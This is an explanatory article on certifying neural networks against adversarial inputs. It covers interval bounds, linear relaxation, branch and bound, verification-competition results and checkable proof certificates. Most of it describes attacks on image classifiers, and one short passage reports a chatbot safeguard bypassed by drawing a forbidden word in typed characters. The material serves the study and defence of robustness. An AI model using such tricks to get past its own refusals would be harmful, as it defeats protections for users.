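# Compact Certification of Large Neural Networks and Robustness to Adversarial Inputs

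## Networks, adversarial inputs and certificates

Neural networks underlie most present-day artificial intelligence, from image classifiers to chatbots. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets a network's behavior by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the network does well on a collection of examples. Neural network certification, or verification, is the branch of computer science that tries to prove that a trained network, such as one that reads traffic signs or advises a pilot, will meet a stated requirement on every input of a certain kind, including inputs nobody has tried. The most studied requirement is robustness, which means that a small change to an input should not change the answer. Ordinary networks fail this requirement badly, and an attacker can deliberately cause them to fail.

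### What a network computes

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and returns another list. It is made up of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that a big enough network with such nonlinear functions can approximate any continuous function.

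Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use an example small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
output = h₁ + h₂

For the input (0.5, 0.5), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. A classifier works the same way on a larger scale, except that its last layer returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A function called softmax usually converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. People read these as probabilities, and the largest is the network's confidence.

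The networks behind chatbots are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and is trained to predict the next one. The network represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention steps update that list with information from earlier tokens, and ordinary layers like those described above update it further. The network then uses the final list to score every possible next token.

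### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the usual term, "adversarial example", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Finding the true minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine that penalised both the size of the change and the network's distance from the wrong answer, and they tuned the balance between the penalties until the label flipped.

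This worked on every picture they tried, in every network they studied, including one with about a billion adjustable numbers. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, they altered a set of pictures so that the network labeled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

Random noise has a much weaker effect. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left 51% of the answers right, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth the size left none right. The adversarial changes also carried over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of 60,000 digits in half, trained a network on each half, and made adversarial digits against one of them. The other network got 5.9% of these wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of similar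 size. When they enlarged the distortion to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while noise of that strength produced only 2.7%. So the two networks shared at least part of the weakness, even though they had no training pictures in common.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace adversarial inputs to 2004, before they had that name, when two groups showed that a few chosen changes to a spam email would get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. Biggio's group and Szegedy's found attacks on neural networks at about the same time, and Goodfellow (2018), one of Szegedy's co-authors, notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that Biggio's paper came out first. Such attacks still work. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, misled ten leading commercial models 77.1% of the time on average with changes of at most 16/255 per pixel, and six of them 47.7% of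 the time with changes half as large.

The limit of 16/255 per pixel uses one of the two usual measures of how far an altered picture lies from the original. This measure is the largest change to any single pixel, which mathematicians call the ℓ∞ norm. The other, the ℓ2 norm, is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Szegedy's group minimised the ℓ2 norm. The two measures can rank alterations in opposite orders. In a picture of a digit with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a largest change of 0.1 and a Euclidean length of 2.8. A single spot of ink that takes one pixel from 0 to 1 has a Euclidean length of only 1, but its largest change is also 1, the maximum possible. A guarantee against the first alteration may therefore not cover the second. Single-pixel changes can also matter in practice. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska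 and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes a network's reading of a traffic light from red to green.

A claim about robustness has to specify which changes to the input are allowed, and this choice is called the threat model. The term is broader in computer security. Biggio and Roli include the attacker's goal and knowledge as well as the attacker's powers, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the network, from "black-box" attackers, who can at most send it inputs and see the answers. For a proof, only the set of allowed changes matters, because if the answer stays the same under every change in the set, the attacker's knowledge makes no difference.

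Choosing a threat model is harder for text, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. A threat model for a language model might instead permit spelling mistakes or the replacement of words by synonyms, but it can easily omit other kinds of changes. For example, NIST mentions an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters. The chatbot refused the request when the word was written plainly but answered it when the word was drawn.

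### Specifications and robustness

Nobody can define mathematically what makes a picture a picture of a cat, which is a large part of why people train networks to recognize one. Albarghouthi concludes that proving such a network correct outright is unrealistic. One can still state particular properties it ought to have. A specification states such a property formally, as a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. It holds if every input that meets the first condition leads to an output that meets the second.

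Robustness is only one property that a network can be required to satisfy. Albarghouthi gives another example, from a network that steers an aircraft clear of others. If the other aircraft is slow and more than 55,947 feet away, and one's own aircraft is fast, then the score for "do nothing" must stay below 1,500 (the network chooses the action with the lowest score). It is not obvious where such numbers come from, and Albarghouthi is among those who hold that writing the specification is harder than verifying it.

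A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the network satisfies the specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes two possible results, a confirmation or a counterexample (a concrete input that violates the specification). Kwiatkowska and Zhang add a third, "inconclusive", which is common in practice.

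The specification that matters most here is local robustness. Write f(x) for the network's scores on an input x, class(f(x)) for the class with the highest score, and ε for the size of change that the threat model permits. The network is locally robust at x if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

In words, no permitted change to x alters the predicted class. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses this form. Other papers, such as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), replace the predicted class on the right-hand side with the correct label. The two forms differ only for inputs that the network already misclassifies. The stricter version, with the correct label, always fails for these inputs, while the formula above can still hold because a wrong prediction can be stable.

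Local robustness is a guarantee about the inputs near one particular input. It doesn't cover the inputs around the next picture, and nobody can list in advance every picture a camera will take. Global robustness is the corresponding guarantee for all inputs, or for a whole distribution of them. No useful classifier can satisfy the most obvious definition, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. If we change a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat in steps shorter than ε, the label has to change at some step, and the pictures just before and after that step violate the requirement.

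Athavale and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only confident answers. Two inputs within ε of each other must get the same class if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold on both. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and a small change turns a 95% dog into a 60% cat. The specification allows this, on the reasoning that a careful operator would discard a 60% answer anyway. A 90% cat would violate it. Because the property is global, a verifier must compare two runs of the network over the whole input space. Earlier tools for this confidence-based property handled about 15 ReLU units. The new verifier handles 500, or six layers of 50.

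### Tests, certificates and explanations

Testing a network on an input shows whether it answers that input correctly. Machine learning relies almost entirely on tests, which work well for estimating how often a network errs on ordinary data, but an attacker does not send ordinary data. DeepMind (2019) described this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain that finding n failures in testing shows there are at least n, whereas security needs an assurance that there are no more than a certain number. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

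Testing every possible input is infeasible. Suppose each pixel in the earlier 784-pixel digit, which has 256 shades of grey, can change by up to 0.1 of the full range. Even a fully black pixel can then take 26 values, so a single handwritten 7 has at least 26⁷⁸⁴ variants, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

A certificate is an object that a checker can use to confirm that a network meets a specification on every input the specification covers. It is compact if checking it takes far less computation than running the network on all those inputs. A certificate need not explain how the network arrives at its output, because specifications concern only inputs and outputs. A long proof by cases, for example, may show that the specification holds without helping the reader understand how the network works.

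The two-input network from earlier is small enough to show how these relate. Suppose its specification is that the output never exceeds 2 when both inputs are between 0 and 1.

- **Test.** The input (0.5, 0.5) gives 1. That is fine, and it leaves infinitely many inputs open.
- **A cheap bound.** Over the whole square h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 1, so the output is at most 3. This covers every input, but it is too loose to establish the specification.
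- **Explanation.** Since neither input is negative, the ReLU in h₁ never does anything, and a line of algebra turns the output into x₁ + max(x₁, x₂). The network adds its first input to the larger of the two.

The certificate follows immediately from the explanation, because neither term can exceed 1. The easily computed bound failed because it assumed that h₁ and h₂ could reach their maximums together, which they cannot. It is much harder to tell whether understanding how a network works can shorten proofs in the same way when the network has billions of weights.

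"Explanation" also has a weaker sense in this field. Many popular methods explain a single decision by scoring how much each pixel contributed to it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang point out that these scores rest on heuristics and can change under small perturbations of the input. The kind of explanation that might help a proof is mechanistic, meaning that it describes the algorithm the weights carry out.

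### The question

Can anyone compactly certify a large network? And does the lack of a certificate make a network less robust?

Some figures give a sense of what "large" means in the first part. Athavale and colleagues put the reach of local robustness tools at thousands of neurons. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) the point where scaling becomes a challenge is a few million. The figures depend on the kind of network and the property, but on either one verification trails well behind attack, which had already succeeded against a network with a billion weights in 2013. (Weights and neurons are different units, and a neuron typically has many weights.)

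The second part, that missing certificates weaken robustness, has precedents. Goodfellow and Papernot argued in 2017 that the weakness of existing defences pointed to the lack of verification, and NIST still describes most defences as empirical, adopted because they appear to work. The claim can mean several things. It may mean that without a certificate, the people responsible for a network do not know where its weak points are. It may mean that they cannot reliably remove the weak points, because they cannot confirm that a fix holds everywhere. Or it may mean that a single property of the network makes it both opaque and easy to fool. Szegedy and colleagues came close to this last idea in their abstract, which attributes the "uninterpretable solutions" that networks learn, and the odd behaviour that may come with them, to the same expressive power that makes networks succeed.

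## How robustness around a single input is proved

To prove that a classifier is locally robust at an input, a verifier compares the scores it gives to different answers. Suppose a network correctly classifies an image as a 7. For each of the nine other digits, the verifier considers the minimum value of the score for 7 minus the score for that digit under the permitted changes. If all nine minimums are positive, no permitted change alters the answer. Finding the exact minimum usually takes too much computation, so verifiers compute a lower bound, a number that the true minimum can't fall below. The proof is complete if all nine lower bounds are positive, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

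The methods differ in how they get the bound, and a network with two inputs is enough to compare them:

z = x₁ − x₂
y = 1 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)

Here y stands for the score difference, so the predicted class stays the same as long as y is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.5), y is 1. The threat model lets each number change by up to 0.3, so both stay between 0.2 and 0.8. This network is simple enough to solve by hand. The two ReLUs are never positive together, so y is 1 − |x₁ − x₂|. The inputs differ by at most 0.6, so the minimum of y is 0.4 and the network is robust around this input. A verifier has to find a positive lower bound on y using a procedure that also works on networks too complex to analyze by hand.

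### Interval bounds

The cheapest procedure, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a layer with weights W and constants b whose inputs lie between l and u:

lowest output = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
highest output = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

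W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. An output is lowest when the positive weights multiply the lowest inputs and the negative weights multiply the highest. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

In the example, z lies between 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Each ReLU therefore lies between 0 and 0.6, and y is at least 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The proof fails because the calculation subtracts both ReLUs at their maximums, which would require z to be 0.6 and −0.6 at once. If each input may move by r instead of 0.3, the true minimum of y is 1 − 2r and the interval bound is 1 − 4r, so intervals can prove robustness only up to half the distance over which it holds.

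The loss of precision grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a layer that computes their sum and their difference. If the next layer adds those results, the output is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats the sum and the difference as unrelated and gives −4 to 4, which is twice as wide as necessary. Each further pair of such layers doubles that factor, so after ten pairs the range is 1,024 times too wide. In general, the width grows like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix after each entry is replaced by its absolute value.

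Vorobyov and Ilyushin also measured this effect, as a by-product of splitting a verifier's work between two graphics processors. To save communication, they used intervals for some of the hidden layers and a tighter method elsewhere, then compared the final bounds with those of the tighter method alone. They tested handwritten-digit networks 256 units wide. In the smallest network, the intervals were never used and the bounds agreed to within rounding error. The bounds were off by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six, which left them valid but too loose to be useful.

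Some theorems suggest that this is a defect of particular networks, and others that it is a defect of intervals themselves. Albarghouthi describes results showing that, for any continuous function, some network approximates it closely and also lets interval analysis prove the required properties, though the construction is likely to be exponentially large. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that, for any network that classifies as few as three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

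### Linear relaxation

A relaxation replaces a network's exact behavior with a simpler set that contains it. Intervals are the crudest relaxation. The CROWN family of methods tracks how quantities depend on each other by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines.

Many ReLUs need no approximation. If the input z to a ReLU can't be negative, the ReLU does nothing, and if z can't be positive, the output is always zero. Only an "unstable" ReLU, whose input ranges from a negative l to a positive u, causes difficulty. For such a unit,

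λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where λ may be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's bent graph, and the lower line passes through the bend.

In the example l is −0.6 and u is 0.6, so ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.3 and ReLU(−z) is at most −0.5z + 0.3. Substituting both gives

y ≥ 1 − (0.5z + 0.3) − (−0.5z + 0.3) = 0.4.

The terms in z cancel, and the bound equals the true minimum. In a deep network, CROWN makes the same kind of substitution layer by layer, starting from the output. It uses the upper or lower line for each unit, depending on the sign of that unit's coefficient. The result is a linear function of the original inputs, whose minimum over a box is easy to compute.

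The slope λ affects the upper bound on y. It did not affect the lower bound above, which used only the upper lines. With slopes λ₁ and λ₂ for the two ReLUs, y is at most 1 − λ₁z + λ₂z. Setting λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0 gives an upper bound of 1.6, while equal slopes give the exact maximum of 1. No fixed rule for choosing slopes is best for every network, so α-CROWN optimizes the slope of each ReLU separately, with the same kind of gradient method used to train networks.

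Several other verifiers use zonotopes, which represent each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared error terms. In the example, x₁ becomes 0.5 + 0.3e₁ and x₂ becomes 0.5 + 0.3e₂, where e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1. The expressions for both ReLUs contain the same e₁ and e₂, so these terms also cancel, and a standard zonotope calculation puts y between 0.4 and 1.

Linear relaxation does not always succeed. The network worked by hand in the previous section has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and output h₁ + h₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its output never exceeds 2, but intervals gave an upper bound of 3. With linear relaxation, h₁ is exact because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. The input to h₂ ranges from −1 to 1, so h₂ is at most 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. The output is then at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which reaches 2.5 when both inputs are 1. This bound is tighter than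 3 but still too loose to prove the specification.

Adjusting the slopes can't help, because the bound uses only the upper line, which is already as low as it can be while staying above the ReLU over the whole range. Any method that relaxes each ReLU as a function of its own input alone can do no better than 2.5. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They used more than 22 years of processor time to find the best bounds that such relaxations can give on networks for digits and small photographs. These bounds were hardly better than those of the fast methods. A wide gap remained between the changes that verifiers could rule out and the changes that attackers could exploit.

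The upper line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u(−l)/(u − l). A wider input range gives a larger gap and makes more ReLUs unstable. These gaps widen the ranges in the next layer, so linear relaxations also lose precision with depth, though more slowly than intervals.

One way past the barrier is to add inequalities, called cutting planes, that relate a unit to other parts of the network. In the example, h₂ is at most 1 − x₂ because x₁ and x₂ are both at most 1. Adding h₁ = x₁ + x₂ to this bound shows that the output is at most 1 + x₁, and therefore at most 2, which proves the specification. Related "multi-neuron" relaxations bound groups of ReLUs jointly. The difficulty is choosing among the enormous number of possible inequalities.

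### Branch and bound

The other way past the barrier is to split the problem into cases. Each case fixes a particular ReLU as on (its input is at least zero) or off (its input is negative), which makes that ReLU linear, so it needs no relaxation. In the original example, y = 1 − z if z is at least zero, and y = 1 + z if z is negative. In both cases y is at least 0.4, and the cases cover every possible z, so the proof is complete. In the second network, the output is 2x₁ when x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ when x₁ < x₂, and neither can exceed 2.

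| Method | Lower bound on y (true minimum 0.4) | Upper bound on h₁ + h₂ (true maximum 2) | Settles every case, given time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.2 | 3 | No |
| Linear relaxation | 0.4 | 2.5 | No |
| Branch and bound | 0.4 | 2 | Yes |

All three methods are sound, meaning they never confirm a false specification. Intervals and linear relaxation are incomplete, because they may return "unknown" however long they run. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, because once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a single linear function and a computer can find its exact minimum.

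Three hundred unstable ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that avoids exponential growth on all networks. In practice, branch and bound avoids checking most of these cases by running a fast bound calculation after each split. If the bound proves the specification for one case, the verifier doesn't split that case further. Otherwise it splits another ReLU. When a network has only a few inputs, the verifier can split the input box instead.

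α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, combines these ideas. Its β part builds the assumption behind a case, such as "this ReLU is off", into the linear bound by means of a multiplier. Any non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound, and the program searches for a good one. This removes the need to solve a separate optimization problem for each case, and a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at the same time. The program also derives cutting planes from combinations of cases that it has already ruled out.

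The benefit of splitting varies widely between networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, included a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It proved 120 of the 121 specifications that any tool proved on a set of malware classifiers, but 161 of 418 on a set of small sentence classifiers.

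In the same competition, Li and Nguyen's program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it has more unstable ReLUs but computes exactly the same function. The rewritten network has the same adversarial inputs as the original but is harder for verifiers to certify. A proof can therefore fail because of how a network represents its function, even if the network is no easier to fool.

### How far the methods reach

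The neural network verification competition VNN-COMP gives each tool a network, a specification and a time limit, on rented hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The year before, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) had ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and the rest by counterexample.

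The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines known techniques (linear relaxation, zonotopes, adjustable slopes) with a fast branch-and-bound program that its makers say may be new. So an AI agent can now help build a verifier that performs nearly as well as one specialists spent years developing. The top tools still use the previous year's general approach of computing linear bounds inside branch and bound.

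Four of the benchmarks show how the results vary with the size and kind of network:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 111 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
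| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The earlier 55,947-foot specification came from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 aircraft networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. When researchers first verified these networks in 2017, a single problem took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 time limit was 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN solved many of the problems in about two seconds.

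The VGGNet16 result is less of an advance in scale than it appears, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. Ladner and colleagues describe specifications that change anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values (224 × 224 pixels with three color values each). They don't say how many of the 18 specifications are at either extreme, or how large the changes are. α,β-CROWN finished 15 of them in under half a minute each and took about 18 minutes for each of the other three. If one input value changes a little, most ReLUs in even a huge network stay on or stay off, and the problem is nearly linear. Another benchmark with networks of up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs was also easy, and seven tools solved either every problem or all but one.

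The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet16 but much harder to certify. They have two or three layers and classify small photographs with about 60% accuracy, and the specification allows changes of only 1/255 per color value. The α,β-CROWN team had simplified them to make verification feasible and had removed images that were easy to certify or easy to attack, so the remaining 200 are harder than average. Attention is one reason the networks are hard to certify. It multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and applies a softmax, and these operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU.

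Activation functions also matter in one set of traffic-sign networks, which round internal values to +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 specifications for these networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and the other nine remain open.

Even for networks trained with certification in mind, hard cases take a lot of computing. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% of them, 2,994 problems, were still unresolved at the limit, and these alone took roughly 35 days of computation. Memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 gigabytes to bound a batch of inputs through a network with one very wide hidden layer, whose weights take up only 4 gigabytes. They halved this by splitting the work between two processors. They also found that in branch and bound, the adjustable slopes take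 up more memory than the weights.

Language models are far larger. Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. It is also a transformer, the kind of network that is hardest to verify for its size. The competition does include a language benchmark, on detecting whether someone is asking a chatbot if it is human and whether a question calls for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier then checks a classifier with about 4,000 parameters over a box of such numbers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems and found 662 of the specifications to be false. Where a specification holds, the proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced the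 numbers, and it covers a new wording of the sentence only if the numbers for that wording fall inside the box.

### Errors in the verifiers

A program that implements a sound method can still contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools at least once gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such cases, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. A new tool, Agate, had 955, which its author attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

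A wrong proof is much harder to notice than a wrong counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. The organizers usually don't know the true answer, so they can catch a false "verified" only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 pictures in about a second each, including dozens on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time after 100 seconds. But the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly every picture with a findable counterexample, so a tool that always answered "verified" would have received the same perfect score. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its result is weak evidence that transformers have become easy to verify.

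Some benchmarks have known answers for this reason. One turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks that violate their specification exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Another hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them, and α,β-CROWN made its one mistake on this benchmark. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* provides 912 pieces of C code, from single activation functions to whole networks, with verdicts established by construction or by exhaustive testing.

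That collection uses program code because computer arithmetic poses a further problem. Most proofs are about real numbers, but computers round. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. A network adds up thousands of products, and the order can differ from one processor to another. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites Jia and Rinard, who in 2020 exploited such errors to find adversarial inputs where a verifier had claimed robustness.

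The competition had to change its rules because of this. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so one tool could prove a specification, another could refute it, and the judges could count both as right. Since 2026 the input must obey the limits exactly. If the output violates the specification only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the organizers don't use the result against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

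Developers usually convert a trained network into a standard file format before verifying it, so the proof is about the converted copy. George and colleagues list ways the copy can differ from the original, such as a different convention for padding the edges of an image, or a conversion that records only the operations used in one sample run. A valid proof about the copy may then not apply to the program in use.

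TorchLean addresses this by defining the network inside Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small, trusted program can check. Outside verifiers may still do the computationally heavy search, but they must supply a certificate, which Lean checks against that definition. Lean has not verified the fast graphics-processor routines that run the network, so these must still be trusted. VNN-COMP only requires a tool that claims a proof to report its verdict, though the organizers describe checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

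## How long a certificate has to be

A proof that a separate program can check would let people rely on a verdict without trusting the verifier, provided they can afford to check it. The compactness of a certificate is the cost of checking it compared with the cost of brute force, which means running the network on every input the specification covers:

compactness ratio = cost of checking ÷ (number of inputs covered × cost of one run)

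A certificate is compact if this ratio is far below 1. The time spent finding the certificate does not count, because one person can find it and everyone else only has to check it.

A certificate can be much faster to check than every possible input and still take too long to be usable. The handwritten 7 described earlier had at least 26⁷⁸⁴ variants, about 10¹¹⁰⁹. A proof that went through all 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations of 300 ReLUs would involve about 10¹⁰¹⁹ times fewer cases than trying every variant, but no computer could check it. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, therefore look at how the checking time grows with the size of the problem. They count a certificate as short if the time needed to check it is at most a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the combined size n of the network and the specification.

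A violation always has a short certificate, because one bad input proves that the network breaks its specification, and checking that input takes one run. Proving that no bad inputs exist takes more than a single input. Branch and bound does this by dividing the problem into cases, and a tree in which every branch splits k times has 2ᵏ cases, or about a million when k is 20.

### What a checkable proof contains

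In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work with tree-shaped proofs. Each fork splits a case in two, according to whether one ReLU is on or off. Each leaf, where a branch ends, holds a list of numbers showing that no violation can occur in that case. A checker confirms that the forks cover every case and then checks each leaf.

The earlier proof that the two-input network's output, h₁ + h₂, never exceeds 2 has a single fork, on h₂. In the first case the output is 2x₁, and multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives the limit. In the second case the output is x₁ + x₂, and adding x₁ ≤ 1 to x₂ ≤ 1 gives the limit. Each leaf only needs to record how many times to use each inequality, which is (2, 0) in the first case and (1, 1) in the second.

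The Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted combination of them reduces to a falsehood such as 0 ≤ −1. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives a checker that tests only whether no multiplier is negative, the variables all cancel, and the number left on the right-hand side is below zero. The checker uses exact fractions, so a rounding error in the verifier cannot make it accept a false proof. The paper also proves that a leaf never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers, where d is the number of variables.

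Checking a leaf takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the network once. The length of the proof depends on how many leaves it has and how many intermediate results the verifier stored.

Isac and colleagues illustrate these intermediate results, which they call lemmas, with a small network whose inputs lie between 1 and 2:

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
f₂ = ReLU(−2f₁)
f₃ = ReLU(f₁)
y = f₂ + 2f₃

The task is to prove that y is never −1 or less. A person can see this at once, since y is a sum of terms that are never negative, but a verifier proceeds mechanically. It supposes that y ≤ −1 and looks for a contradiction. Write b₃ for the input to the last ReLU, so that f₁ − b₃ = 0. The verifier first learns two lemmas. One is that f₂ = 0, because −2f₁ cannot be positive. The other is that b₃ ≤ 0, because y ≤ −1 leaves no room for a positive f₃. It then multiplies f₁ − b₃ = 0 by −1 and f₂ + 2f₃ − y =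 0 by −2, and adds the results:

−f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0

(Multipliers may be negative here because these are equations, not inequalities.) The three ReLU outputs are at least 0, b₃ is at most 0 and y is at most −1, so the left side is at most −2 and cannot equal 0. The multipliers −1 and −2 therefore prove that the supposition was false.

### Shortening and sharing proofs

Neither lemma is necessary in this example. The combination uses f₂ ≥ 0, which holds for any ReLU, rather than f₂ = 0. It does use b₃ ≤ 0, but b₃ is at most 1 anyway because the two inputs differ by at most 1, and with this weaker bound the left side is still at most −1. Isac and colleagues automate this reasoning with a program that traces which lemmas each leaf depends on, deletes the others, and then drops any lemma whose removal still leaves a contradiction.

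On six sets of networks, their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. In exchange, verification took 7% to 20% longer. The averages for three of the sets show how large these proofs are:

| Networks | Vectors per proof, before → after | Checking time, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (300 ReLUs) | 302,000 → 53,000 | 66 s → 8 s |
| Digit classifier (1,750 ReLUs) | 49,000 → 12,000 | 1,633 s → 365 s |
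| Small network with other activation functions | 55,000 → 35,000 | 2.7 s → 1.9 s |

A vector here is a list of multipliers for one leaf or lemma. Without the new method, the verifier also ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. The simplest version of the method, which only traces dependencies, never ran out of memory, but it exceeded the five-hour limit on 29 problems.

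Even the shortened ACAS Xu proofs contain about four vectors for each of the network's 13,000 parameters, so the certificate is much larger than the network. Verifiers that produce no proof, such as α,β-CROWN, are much faster. Deleting lemmas removes no forks or leaves, so it cannot stop a proof tree from growing exponentially.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose to reduce the number of forks by merging neurons with similar ranges and certifying the smaller network that results. The certificate then needs a second part, which proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. They presented this as work in progress and had not yet measured how much shorter the proofs become.

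Parts of a proof can also be reused. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied this mainly for an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. A 784-pixel digit has about 80 million different sets of three pixels. Each set is a separate region to verify, although verifiers can reduce the number by proving larger groups of pixels at once. All the regions surround the same picture, so they are often similar by the later layers. A verifier can therefore prove once that every combination of values within some box at layer k leads to the right answer, and store that box as a template. Any later region that falls inside the box at layer k needs no further proof.

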